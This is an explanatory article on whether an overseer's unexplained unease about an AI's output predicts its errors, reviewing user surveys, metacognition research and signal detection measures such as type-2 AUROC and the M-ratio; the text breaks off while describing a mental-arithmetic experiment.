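# Does an Overseer's Unexplained Unease Predict AI Error?

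## What is a vague sense that an AI's answer is wrong?

AI systems write computer code, summarise documents and answer factual questions, and they make mistakes in all of this work. Someone usually has to decide whether an output is good enough to use. This overseer may be a programmer reviewing a change, an editor, a doctor or a student. Unease is an overseer's feeling that an output is wrong when they cannot say what is wrong with it. Psychologists who study metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, have measured related feelings since the 1960s, mostly people's feelings about their own memory and reasoning. There is much less direct evidence on the newer question of whether unease about an AI's work predicts its errors.

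A programmer asks a model for a function that converts hotel bookings between time zones. She reads the code line by line and runs the tests, which all pass. She cannot name a defect, but she still feels that something is wrong with the code when she approves it and afterward. A month later, either a guest has arrived on the day the clocks changed and found no room, or nothing has gone wrong. Her feeling is useful to her employer only if the changes she feels uneasy about approving cause problems more often than the ones she approves calmly.

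People approve faulty AI output often enough for this question to matter in practice. In the survey in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 115 of the 116 software developers had at least once accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Developers who more often accepted code because it "looks right" also reported more of these bugs (a correlation of .66). The figures don't separate calm approvals from uneasy ones, so they can't show whether unease could have identified the bad code.

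### How users say they notice errors

Some users describe a feeling like the programmer's. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 ChatGPT users, most of whom said they could generally judge its accuracy, especially on subjects they knew. One participant was less sure how to judge accuracy but said they could sometimes tell that an answer was incorrect because it seemed "a weird way to say it", and another spoke of an intuition.

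Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people about hallucinations, the false but plausible statements that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) produce. Nearly all the participants were in Germany, Switzerland or Austria. About two thirds of the users in the sample had encountered hallucinations. Of that group, 58% said they noticed the error because the content was poor, and only 5%, about six people, named intuition or common sense. One respondent wrote of following "my gut instinct" when an answer seemed strange.

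The 5% may understate how often a feeling comes first. People recalling an error for a survey have usually learned what it was, and they may not mention the hunch that made them check. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) found a far larger share when they asked 63 final-year computer engineering students how they identify hallucinations. Of 96 usable comments, some 46% described verification, such as running the code or looking the claim up, and the rest described a direct impression of the answer. But those impressions include complaints about missing sources, repetition and excessive length, which are specific faults a student can point to. The comment closest to unease came from a student who notices answers far from what one would expect "even though you don't know how to solve it". Much of the gap between the two studies is probably due to differences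 in what the researchers counted as intuition.

Some people already use this feeling to decide what to check. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 99 (11%) said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. One respondent reads through the results and, "if something seems off", asks someone or searches. Kelley and colleagues warn that when an output contains only errors that are hard to spot, nothing looks suspicious and the user skips the check.

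These accounts show that people have this feeling, but they cannot show that it is accurate, because people can report only the errors they eventually caught. None of the four studies counted how often the same people felt uneasy about a correct answer or felt nothing about a wrong one. Someone who felt uneasy about a random tenth of answers would still be right some of the time over a year, and would probably remember those cases.

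### What unease is not

Everyday talk of something "seeming off" covers several states, and four of them are easy to mistake for unease.

An identified objection comes with a reason that someone else can check, such as a citation that does not exist or a total that does not match the column above it. Unease often turns into an objection. When a programmer uneasy about some code finds the line that ignores daylight saving time, that line becomes her reason for rejecting the code, and the feeling no longer matters. Ryser and colleagues count common sense together with intuition, but it often belongs with objections, since a reader who finds that an answer contradicts everyday knowledge can usually say which piece of knowledge it contradicts.

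When overseers have low confidence in their own ability to spot errors, their doubt is about themselves rather than a particular answer. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 44.8% of the developers said they read AI-generated code but expect to miss subtle errors. This expectation is sensible and quite possibly accurate, but it applies equally to good and bad code.

General distrust of AI is just as unselective. One respondent to Ryser and colleagues' questionnaire saw an example of a hallucination in it and wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Even if this feeling is justified, it can't be used to distinguish wrong answers from right ones because it applies to all of them. Unease, by contrast, is a reaction to a particular output that the person did not have to the previous one.

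Surprise at an unfamiliar style is the hardest of the four to distinguish from a vague sense that an answer is wrong, because it also concerns a particular output and often comes without a reason. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how developers discuss AI-assisted work, quotes one developer on a comment that "smells like AI but I just can't prove it". This hunch is about who wrote the text, which doesn't directly show whether the text is right, since models and people can both write correct or faulty code. *Vibe coding* (2025), a study of people who program by conversing with a model, reports that experienced programmers intuitively sense whether AI-generated code uses the right level of abstraction, but code that uses the wrong level can still give correct results.

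The ChatGPT user's "weird way to say it" is a borderline case between unease and a reaction to style. Odd wording might come from a model that has no real answer, or it might be how the model writes. The feeling was about style if rewriting the answer in a familiar style would remove it, and it was unease if it would persist until someone found a fault or showed convincingly that there was none. Overseers cannot always run this test on themselves, and in practice the feeling is likely to be some mixture of the two.

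### What is such a feeling about?

Unease seems to belong to what philosophers and psychologists call epistemic, or metacognitive, feelings. In *Metacognitive Feelings*, Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024) distinguish these from metacognitive judgments. A judgment that one is probably mistaken comes from explicit, deliberate inference, whereas the corresponding feeling comes from an automatic evaluation and is pleasant or unpleasant. They list 23 candidate feelings from earlier research, including déjà vu, confusion, surprise and the "aha" experience.

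A quiz contestant who presses the buzzer before the answer comes to mind is acting on a feeling of knowing. The feeling of rightness is the sense that reasoning or a decision has gone well. The feeling of error is the sense that one's own calculation, inference or action has gone wrong, as when someone finishes a sum and feels that it contains a mistake. *Epistemic feelings, epistemic emotions* (Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian, 2014) describes the feeling of error as apparently groundless, arising independently of the available evidence.

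A feeling can be informative even when its grounds aren't visible. Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian describe a 1965 experiment in which the psychologist J. T. Hart asked people about items they had failed to recall. When people had a feeling of knowing an item, they were more likely to pick it out later from among wrong alternatives. In this case, the feeling predicted the state of their own memory.

Arango-Muñoz (2014), in *The nature of epistemic feelings*, observes that a person in such a state is aware of the feeling's positive or negative tone but not of what it concerns. This fits the programmer well. Someone who leaves the house feeling that they have forgotten something knows there is a gap, and only one particular object will fill it. According to Arango-Muñoz, the feeling of error comes after a person completes a mental act and prompts them to verify the result.

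Unease about a model's answer fits the definition of epistemic feelings less well. Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian reserve the term "epistemic feeling" for feelings about one's own mental capacities and processes. They exclude feelings about the outside world, such as the feeling that it is going to rain, and social feelings, such as the feeling that someone is lying. Unease about a model's answer looks at least as much like these as like the feeling of error. The programmer did not write the booking code, so any mistake in it is not hers. She might also have a feeling of error about her own reading, a sense that she skipped a branch of the logic. That would be a different state, but she might well be unable to tell the two apart.

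Philosophers disagree about what even a plain feeling of uncertainty is about. Spatan (2024), in *Some Worries About the Probability Account of the Feelings of (Un)Certainty*, illustrates the dispute with a traveller who locks her front door and then wonders whether the stove is off. On the metacognitive account, her feeling comes from evaluating her own grounds for believing that the stove is off as too thin. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that the feeling is directly about the world. He thinks a person feels uncertain when they appraise an action as unlikely to succeed, or not likely enough given the stakes and their tolerance for risk.

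Experiments on animals have not resolved the dispute. In one that Spatan describes, people and rhesus monkeys had to classify a display as densely or sparsely filled with pixels. A correct answer earned a reward, a wrong one brought an unwelcome pause, and a third response skipped the trial. Both species skipped more often as the displays approached the boundary between dense and sparse. The skipping alone does not show whether a monkey is registering a fact about the task, that neither answer is likely to earn a reward, or something about its own processing of the display. Spatan leaves the animals aside and argues that a probability estimate is not enough for self-reflecting humans, because their feelings of certainty vary in ways that their estimates do not.

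On both accounts, unease depends on more than the output itself. If Carruthers is right, the same code could trouble a reviewer at a hospital but not a hobbyist, because the stakes are higher at the hospital. On the metacognitive account, unease can vary with how easily the reviewer processed the code.

### Evidence about the output, or doubt about the verdict

In oversight, the dispute is about whether unease is weak evidence about the output or doubt about the overseer's own verdict. In the first case, the overseer is reacting to a feature of the code or text that is more common in wrong outputs than in right ones. In the second, the overseer has called the output acceptable but senses that the judgement was shaky.

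A sense that an AI's answer is wrong can look the same as doubt about one's own verdict when the overseer has accepted the answer, since mistakenly accepting an answer means letting a wrong one through. But the two respond to different circumstances. An overseer who read in haste has reason to doubt the verdict even if the answer is perfect. An overseer who rejected an answer and now doubts the rejection has some reason to think the answer is right.

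Most laboratory research on metacognition examines people's doubt about their own judgements. A participant recalls a word, solves a problem or classifies a display, then rates their confidence, and the experimenter checks whether confidence was lower when the participant was wrong. Dokic (2014), in *Feelings of (Un)Certainty and Margins for Error*, defends a similar philosophical thesis, also about a person's own judgements. He argues that in normal conditions felt certainty about what one sees tracks whether the belief is safe, meaning roughly that the same way of forming it would not easily have produced a false one.

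To be useful for oversight, a feeling of unease must separate a model's wrong outputs from its right ones. Good results in confidence experiments do not guarantee this. A participant who mainly doubted their own hasty rejections would appear self-aware in such an experiment, but those doubts would not help catch the wrong outputs they had accepted.

The claim that unease tracks error therefore has two parts. The overseer must feel uneasy more often about wrong outputs than about right ones. Unease must also add information to the explicit verdict, so that among the outputs the overseer has accepted, those that caused unease turn out wrong more often than those that did not. This second property is called incremental validity, and a feeling can lack it even when it is much more common on wrong outputs. Suppose the programmer reviews 200 answers, 40 of them wrong, and notes her first impression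 of each before she decides whether to accept it.

| Her decision and first impression | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected, uneasy | 15 | 0 |
| Rejected, calm | 5 | 0 |
| Accepted, uneasy | 5 | 40 |
| Accepted, calm | 15 | 120 |

She felt uneasy about half of the wrong answers (20 of 40) and a quarter of the right ones (40 of 160), so her feeling meets the first condition. But among the answers she accepted, one in nine was wrong whether she had felt uneasy (5 of 45) or not (15 of 135). Her unease may have helped her find faults before she decided, but rechecking the accepted answers that made her uneasy would find errors at the same rate as rechecking the others. If 10 of the 20 wrong answers she accepted had made her uneasy, the error rate would be 20% among the accepted answers that made her uneasy and just under 8% among the rest, and she would know which group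 to recheck first.

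## How can one measure whether the feeling predicts error?

One can use signal detection theory to measure how well an overseer's unease distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones. The measure combines how often the overseer feels uneasy about wrong outputs with how often they feel uneasy about right ones, and it separates the ability to tell them apart from a general readiness to report unease.

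### Telling wrong answers from right ones

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the theory with the example of someone on a foggy night who hears what may be footsteps, sees a vague outline, and has to decide whether a person is approaching. The theory assumes that the brain combines these clues into a single number, the strength of the evidence that somebody is there. The number is higher on average when somebody is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next, so it is sometimes higher for an empty street than for an occupied one.

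A reviewer of AI output is in much the same position. Suppose she sees 100 answers from a model, 30 of them wrong, and rejects 20.

| | She rejects it | She accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 18 (hits) | 12 (misses) | 30 |
| Right answer | 2 (false alarms) | 68 (correct acceptances) | 70 |

Her hit rate, the share of wrong answers she rejects, is 18 out of 30, or 60%. Her false-alarm rate, the share of right answers she rejects, is 2 out of 70, or about 3%.

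Each answer can be placed on a line that runs from weak to strong evidence of a fault. The right answers form a bell-shaped hump toward the weak end, and the wrong answers form another hump further along. The humps overlap because some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer rejects every answer beyond a certain point on the line, called her criterion. The wrong answers she rejects are hits, and the right answers she rejects are false alarms.

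The measure d' is the distance between the centres of the two humps, in standard deviations. In its basic form it assumes that both humps are normal distributions with the same spread. The formula is

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the reviewer, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(3%) is about −1.9, which gives a d' of about 2.2. Someone who could not tell right answers from wrong ones at all would have a d' of 0. If she had raised no false alarms, the formula would have given infinity. Landy describes the usual remedy, which is to add half a case to the cells of the table before calculating.

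Her criterion is strict, so she rejects an answer only on strong evidence. If she moved it to the midpoint between the humps, her d' would stay the same, but she would reject about 26 of the 30 wrong answers and about 10 of the 70 right ones. She would still give 86 correct verdicts out of 100, so one could not detect the change from her percentage of correct verdicts. Which criterion is better depends on how common wrong answers are and how bad it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one.

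*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes this framework for human oversight of AI in general, covering unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies it to tests of how well job candidates check AI work. The tests include both known errors and true statements, because counting only the errors caught would reward candidates for suspecting everything.

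### Scoring the feeling against the verdict

The calculation so far scores the reviewer's verdicts. To score her feelings, psychologists repeat the analysis, this time testing whether her confidence separates her correct verdicts from her mistaken ones. They call the analysis of verdicts type 1 and the analysis of confidence type 2. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) sets out a type-2 table in which high confidence in a correct verdict is a hit and high confidence in a mistaken one is a false alarm.

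When the reviewer accepts an answer, she doubts her verdict in the same cases where she feels uneasy about the output, so we can use the same table to score her unease. Suppose she felt uneasy about 6 of the 12 wrong answers and 17 of the 68 right answers that she accepted.

| Accepted answers | Calm (high confidence) | Uneasy (low confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, so her verdict was correct | 51 (type-2 hits) | 17 (type-2 misses) |
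| Wrong, so her verdict was mistaken | 6 (type-2 false alarms) | 6 (type-2 correct rejections) |

Six of the 23 accepted answers that made her uneasy were wrong (26%), compared with 6 of the 57 she accepted calmly (about 11%). The error rate was therefore more than twice as high among the answers that made her uneasy.

Researchers often summarise such a table with the gamma correlation, which compares pairs. Matching each of the 12 wrong answers with each of the 68 right ones gives 816 pairs. In 306 of them (6 × 51) she felt uneasy about only the wrong answer, and in 102 (6 × 17) about only the right one. In the other 408 she felt the same about both. Gamma ignores these ties:

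gamma = (306 − 102) / (306 + 102) = 0.5

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that unease and error are unrelated.

AUROC counts each tie as half a success:

AUROC = (306 + 204) / 816 = 0.625

Suppose a colleague draws one wrong and one right answer at random from those the overseer accepted, and guesses which is wrong from the overseer's unease, tossing a coin when there is a tie. The colleague will be right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This probability equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots hits against false alarms as the threshold for suspecting an answer is loosened. Landy proves that the two are equal.

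Both figures measure the incremental validity of her unease, because they use only answers she had already accepted. Other ways of scoring the same review would make her unease look more useful than it is. Suppose she had also felt uneasy at first about all 20 answers she rejected. The AUROC of her unease across all 100 answers would then be 0.76, but much of that would come from errors she caught anyway. A type-2 analysis of all 100 verdicts would also give her a higher score for doubting her mistaken rejections. If she was confident in 17 of her 18 sound rejections and doubted both of the mistaken ones, her type-2 AUROC would be 0.68.

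The 0.625 figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 missed errors. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.47 to 0.78, so this review alone could not show that her unease was better than guessing. At the same rates, she would need to review about 650 answers to narrow the margin to about 0.06 either way.

### Why raw scores rise with skill

People who are better at the task usually get better type-2 scores, even with no special insight into their own mistakes. Fleming and Lau explain why with the extreme case of someone who guesses on every trial and is right half the time. Nothing in that person's experience distinguishes the right guesses from the wrong ones, so their confidence cannot predict their accuracy, however good they are at introspection.

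The same thing happens to a lesser degree between the extremes. Imagine that two reviewers both set their criterion at the midpoint, and that their confidence makes full use of the evidence behind their verdicts. If one has a d' of 1 and the other a d' of 2, signal detection theory predicts type-2 AUROCs of about 0.66 and 0.80 across all their verdicts. The second reviewer's confidence looks much more informative, but only because she is better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

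Maniscalco and Lau introduced meta-d' in 2012 to deal with this problem. It is the d' that an ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the available evidence, would need in order to produce the confidence ratings a person gave. Since meta-d' has the same units as d', researchers can divide meta-d' by d' to get the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 1 means the person's confidence is as informative as their task performance allows.

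Suppose an ideal reviewer had the same d' and criterion as the actual reviewer and also felt uneasy about a quarter of the right answers she accepted. The model predicts that she would feel uneasy about roughly 10 of the 12 wrong answers she accepted. The actual reviewer felt uneasy about 6. Her ratings match those expected from an ideal reviewer with a d' of only about 1.05, so her M-ratio is just under a half. Noise that affects confidence ratings but not decisions can cause such a shortfall. In *HMeta-d*, Fleming (2017) added random noise to the evidence behind the confidence ratings in a simulation with a d' of 2, and the M-ratio fell to about 0.64.

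The M-ratio can also exceed 1. Fleming suggests this may happen because people draw on hunches when they rate their confidence, or keep processing what they saw after they have decided. A ratio above 1 would be the most interesting result for oversight, because it would suggest that the feeling contained information the verdict had not used.

AUROC and the M-ratio can lead to opposite conclusions. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) had three language models classify sentences and rate their confidence in their answers. A Mistral model classifying sentences as written or spoken had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than a DeepSeek model classifying sentences as positive or negative. The Mistral model's lower AUROC was in line with its lower d'.

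A manager who wants to know whether rechecking the uneasy cases will find missed errors needs the AUROC among accepted answers. If that figure is low, the M-ratio helps to show whether the reviewer monitors her own judgement poorly or has too little evidence to monitor. One can also remove the effect of skill by comparing only people who do equally well at the task. Hohendorf and Bauer (2023), in *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder*, took this approach in a review of 20 studies, leaving out any in which the patients and the comparison group performed differently.

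### What the measures still get wrong

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on large existing data sets. The participants made simple visual judgements, such as whether a display held more X's or O's, and rated their confidence, so the errors were their own rather than an AI's. Rahnev compared scores from hard and easy versions of a task. He also recoded the ratings to imitate people who generally report lower or higher confidence. The table gives the average change in four of the measures, in standard deviations. A good measure would stay close to zero in both columns.

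| Measure | Change when the task is easier | Change when confidence is generally higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | +2.95 | −0.61 |
| Type-2 AUROC | +2.29 | +0.51 |
| Meta-d' | +2.47 | +0.44 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | +0.27 |

Meta-d' alone depends on performance about as heavily as the older measures do. Dividing it by d' removes most of that dependence but slightly overcorrects. The second column is more surprising, because a person's general level of confidence biased AUROC in Rahnev's data, although Fleming and Lau had recommended AUROC as free of that bias.

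The reviewer's figures show how such a bias can arise. Suppose she becomes stricter about what she calls unease, and now reports it for 3 of the 12 wrong answers and 6 of the 68 right ones. On the normal-curve model, her feelings separate the two groups as well as before, but gamma rises from 0.50 to 0.55 and AUROC falls from 0.625 to 0.58. The direction in which each figure moves depends on her initial threshold. A yes-or-no report gives only one point on the curve, and the AUROC calculation fills in the rest with straight lines. Ratings on a scale give several points and make the result less dependent on where she sets her threshold.

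The M-ratio divides by d', so it becomes unstable when d' is close to zero. Rahnev advises using tasks with a d' above 1, which corresponds to about 69% correct. But d' falls when a task goes beyond what the overseer knows, so the M-ratio is least dependable when people most want to know whether a feeling can still help.

Mixing easy and hard cases can also inflate these scores. A reviewer may feel uneasy about every answer on tax law and calm about every answer on geography. If the model makes more mistakes about tax law, her unease will predict error across the whole set, even if she has no sense of which tax answers are wrong. A manager could get the same benefit by rechecking all the tax answers without asking her. Researchers can separate this effect of topic from an ability to sense which individual answers are wrong by calculating AUROC within each topic.

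Wrong answers range from the absurd to the almost right, so unease about them probably varies more than unease about right answers. That would violate the equal-spread assumption behind the usual d' and meta-d'. AUROC does not need that assumption.

The measures work better for groups than for individuals. With 100 trials per person, the scores Rahnev calculated from odd and even trials agreed closely, with average correlations above 0.83 for every measure. With 50 trials, agreement was poor. When the same people returned on different days, the reliability of the M-ratio was only 0.42, even with 400 trials a day. This last result comes from a single data set of 70 people, but it is a reason to be careful about singling out one reviewer as having good instincts.

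### Sensitivity and calibration

All of these measures concern sensitivity, which is whether the feeling is stronger when there is an error. Calibration is whether the probabilities a person states match how often they are right, and a person can have either property without the other.

Of the 80 answers the reviewer accepted, 68 were right, or 85%. If she had written "85% sure" beside each, she would be perfectly calibrated, but her ratings would be useless for finding the 12 errors, and their AUROC would be 0.5. Servajean and Servajean describe the opposite case, someone who states 100% confidence in every correct response and 99% in every mistaken one. If the reviewer did this, her AUROC would be a perfect 1, and a colleague who rechecked the 99% answers would find all 12 errors. But anyone who took her numbers literally would expect almost no errors among the 80.

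A score that combines the two properties can rank a reviewer who doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones above a reviewer who does. The Brier score, which Fleming and Lau discuss, is the average squared gap between the stated probability that an answer is right and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The reviewer who writes 85% every time scores about 0.13, which is better than the score of about 0.15 for the reviewer who separates the answers perfectly.

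Sensitivity is usually harder to improve than calibration. Li and Steyvers (2025) explain in *Beyond Accuracy* that developers can often correct an AI's poor calibration afterwards by converting its confidence scores into more realistic ones, but an AI that does not rank its correct predictions above its mistaken ones typically needs a different design or more training. The same is true of a person. Once a manager knows that 26% of the reviewer's uneasy acceptances are wrong, he can treat "uneasy" as meaning a 26% chance of error, whatever number she would have given. No conversion will help if her unease is equally common on right and wrong answers.

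### What an adequate study needs

To calculate incremental validity, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong, including those with errors that no participant catches. Surveys cannot reveal those errors. Researchers can plant errors in correct answers, which is cheap and gives them full control, but planted errors may look different from the ones models make. Having experts verify a model's real answers avoids that problem but costs more.

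Participants should rate their unease on a scale right after reading the AI's output and before checking it. If a programmer runs the tests first, her rating will partly reflect the results. Participants should also say whether they can name a fault, so that researchers can separate unease from identified objections. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which is unrelated to Li and Steyvers' article with the same main title, takes a similar precaution with language models as the overseers. When an overseer rejects a faulty recommendation, the study records whether it names the criterion the recommendation violated, so that general suspicion is not counted as detection.

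The participant must then explicitly accept or reject the output, because incremental validity concerns only accepted outputs. The M-ratio compares confidence with verdicts on the assumption that both draw on much the same evidence, but a participant who checks an answer after rating her unease has more evidence for her verdict than she had for her rating. Her M-ratio could be low for that reason alone. A second rating, of her confidence just after the verdict, would suit the M-ratio better, while the early rating would serve for incremental validity.

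Researchers need to measure a reviewer's competence separately, by having her judge other outputs of the same kind without help. They can't use d' from the main task, because her unease may have influenced the verdicts used to calculate it. With a separate test, they can examine whether unease is less informative in less competent reviewers, or whether those reviewers simply miss more errors.

Studies of people checking AI output often record which outputs were wrong and how participants judged them. In the two online experiments of *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, participants confirmed or rejected information that an AI system had extracted. The information they received beforehand and the way the task presented its material affected how well they detected errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates d' from how often people accept correct and incorrect advice that conflicts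 with their own first decision. For some data sets, the researchers had to infer these rates by comparing people who received advice with people who did not.

A graded rating of unease before checking is the part most often missing from such studies, and a separate test of competence is also uncommon, though nobody seems to have counted these omissions systematically. Li and Steyvers varied how informative confidence was in their experiment, but it was the AI's confidence, which they showed to participants as an aid.

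## Where does a feeling of error come from, and how well does it track one's own mistakes?

When people feel they have got a sum wrong, they have usually just given the answer that seemed best to them. If the feeling came only from the evidence behind that answer, they might be unsure of it, but they could hardly think it more likely wrong than right, because then they would have answered differently. Psychologists have therefore looked for other sources of the feeling: how hard the answer was to produce, a clash with another possible answer, evidence that arrives after the decision, and a second evaluation that runs partly apart from the first. Several of these may apply to the same sum. The evidence for them comes from experiments on people's own errors in perception, arithmetic and short reasoning problems.

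### Ease of answering

The simplest cue is fluency, the ease with which something is read, recalled or worked out. In the psychologist Valerie Thompson's theory, intuition supplies a first answer, and the speed of that answer determines how right it feels. A slow, laboured answer feels less right, so the person is more likely to go back over it.

Thompson and two colleagues tested this in *Matching bias on the selection task* (2013). They gave 104 people a version of a well-known puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, such as "every card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other." Many people choose the A and the 3 because the rule mentions them, although nothing on the back of the 3 could disprove the rule. Taking one card at a time, participants gave a fast first answer, rated how right it felt, and then had as long as they liked to reconsider. Answers that matched the rule's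 wording came faster and felt more right than other answers. People also spent less time rethinking them and changed them less often.

Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues, in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, distinguish how quickly a first answer comes to mind from how easy the question is to read. In two of their experiments, the speed of the answer reliably predicted the feeling of rightness. Someone overseeing an AI system mostly reads its answers, so ease of reading may matter more there, especially when the text is polished.

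Fluency helps people detect errors only where wrong answers are harder to produce than right ones. This is probably true of long multiplication, where someone who hesitates is more likely to have lost track of a digit. But in the card puzzle, a tempting wrong choice comes easily and therefore feels right.

### Two answers in competition

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people asked for the ball's price say 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents; if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the feeling of error depended only on fluency, people who say 10 cents would feel fine about their answer. The psychologist Wim De Neys argues that many of them have some doubt, because the problem also prompts a weaker intuition that conflicts with their answer.

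This idea also avoids a circularity in the older picture of fast and slow thinking. If only deliberate thought could detect a wrong intuition, it would have to be running already to determine whether it was needed. *Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation* describes the alternative, in which a clash between two automatic intuitions sets off deliberation.

De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011), in *Biased but in Doubt*, looked for this doubt in confidence ratings. In one of their problems, a person drawn at random from 995 women and 5 men is an engineering student who likes beer and loud music. The stereotype suggests a man, but the numbers make a woman more likely. The 247 students in the first experiment got only 20% of such problems right, compared with 95% when the stereotype and the numbers agreed. Their confidence was about 10 percentage points lower on the conflicting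 problems, even when the researchers counted only the wrong answers. The drop remained when the researchers compared only each student's first problem, so it did not come from students gradually working out the experiment's purpose. A second experiment with a different kind of probability problem produced a similar drop.

*Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation* reports an experiment with 263 people that varied the amount of conflict by making some descriptions fit two stereotypes instead of one. As the conflict increased, people became less confident and took longer to answer.

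These results show that people respond to tricky problems, but not that they sense their own errors. To test whether they do, one has to compare right and wrong answers to the same kind of problem.

*Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Mata, 2023) made that comparison. In the first of four studies, 59 students answered three trick problems like the bat-and-ball problem and ten general knowledge questions. They were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones on both tests, but the gap was smaller for the trick problems. They were as confident in their wrong answers to trick problems as in their right answers to general knowledge questions. A later study used 20 problems, each in a tricky version and a plain one, and again found a smaller gap for the tricky versions. Mata concludes that people who fall for a trick are mostly unaware of any other answer. When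 earlier researchers pointed out the correct answer as a possibility, people's confidence in their wrong answers fell sharply.

Conflict therefore seems to produce some doubt, but the appeal of the intuitive answer hides much of it. De Neys and Mata disagree partly about how to describe the doubt that remains. De Neys and colleagues treat a 10-point drop in confidence as a sign that people know their answer is questionable. Mata objects that people who realise they are wrong should report low confidence, not just somewhat lower confidence than usual.

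### Evidence that arrives after the decision

A typist who hits the wrong key often notices a moment later, before looking at the screen. Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, credit Patrick Rabbitt's experiments in the 1960s with showing that people detect such errors because they continue to process information after they respond. A fast response uses only the evidence available at that moment, and evidence that arrives afterward can make the person doubt it.

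Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, give a simple model of this. A participant judges whether dots on a screen are moving left or right. The true direction is coded as −1 for left and +1 for right, and each sample of evidence equals that value plus random noise. She answers "right" if the evidence is above zero and "left" if it is below. Suppose the first sample is −0.3, so she presses "left", and then a second sample of +1.2 arrives. The total is now +0.9, which favours "right". If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, she should now think there is only a 14% chance that "left" was correct.

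This explains how someone can think their own answer is probably wrong. They gave the answer that seemed best at the time, and they now have more evidence. This explanation fits rushed errors best. An overseer who approved some code an hour ago and has not thought about it since has gained no new evidence of this kind.

### A second evaluation of the same problem

Fleming and Daw's more general model does not need any evidence to arrive late. It has two internal quantities, which can exist at the same time. The decision variable determines the answer, and the confidence variable is what the person uses to judge that answer. Both are noisy readings of the same fact:

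decision variable = true direction + noise with standard deviation σ_act

confidence variable = true direction + noise with standard deviation σ_conf

The two noises have a correlation, ρ. At ρ = 0 they are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 they rise and fall together. The person cannot consult the decision variable directly when judging her answer. She works out the probability that it is correct from the confidence variable, the answer she gave, and some idea of how reliable her answers usually are.

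If there is only one variable, the same evidence supplies both the answer and the confidence. With a reading of −0.3 and a noise of 1, she says "left" and gives that answer a 65% chance of being correct. A weaker reading would bring that figure closer to 50%, so she can feel that she is guessing. She can never feel that she is wrong, though, because that would take a figure below 50%, and a reading that favoured "right" would have made her say "right".

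With two variables she can. Suppose both noises have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated, which makes her answers correct 84% of the time. She has said "left", but her confidence variable is at +1.5, which favours "right" by about 20 to 1. Her answer is also evidence. She says "left" 84% of the time when the dots move left and 16% when they move right, so her answer favours "left" by about 5.3 to 1. Together, the odds are nearly 4 to 1 in favour of "right", so she should give her answer a 21% chance of being correct.

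How often she catches her errors this way depends heavily on the correlation. The table shows the share of her errors that she would judge more likely wrong than right, with both noises held at 1.

| Correlation between the two noises | Share of errors detected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 0% |

She makes an error when noise pushes the decision variable to the wrong side of zero. If the noise in the confidence variable is highly correlated with that noise, the confidence variable is usually wrong at the same time and in the same direction, so it supports the wrong answer. Doubling the standard deviation of the confidence variable's noise to 2, with the correlation still at 0, also reduces the share of errors she detects, from 57% to 12%. Her accuracy on the task is 84% in every row.

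The model can also produce M-ratios above 1, which Fleming and Daw say they often see in experiments. This happens when the confidence variable is precise and contains information that the decision did not use.

Another prediction is that people should judge the accuracy of their answer better after committing to it, because the answer is evidence. Fleming and Daw found support for this in an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people decided whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Those who rated their confidence after deciding distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than those who rated it before. For the same reason, an overseer's rating of her unease might be somewhat less accurate if she gives it before her verdict.

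Fleming and Daw's model uses the same mathematics whether the decision variable belongs to the person judging the answer or to someone else. They introduce the model with two people, one who answers and one who rates the answer, and they expect the correlation to be lower than it is within a single person. This is therefore the mechanism that most clearly applies to checking someone else's work, although the model cannot show how well people do it. Fleming and Daw do not claim that people always judge themselves this way, and simpler models reproduce several of the same patterns in confidence ratings.

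### A direct test with mental arithmetic

*Oops, scratch that! Monitoring one's own errors during mental calculation* (Fernandez Cruz, Arango-Muñoz and Volz, 2016) measured most directly how well the feeling tracks error. Participants saw three numbers, such as 12, 21 and 30, and had to say whether the middle one was exactly halfway between the other two. They had at most 2.5 seconds, and the limit tightened if they answered quickly and correctly. They then had two seconds to say whether they felt they had made an error. If they said no, they rated their confidence in the answer from 1 to 6. They got no feedback.

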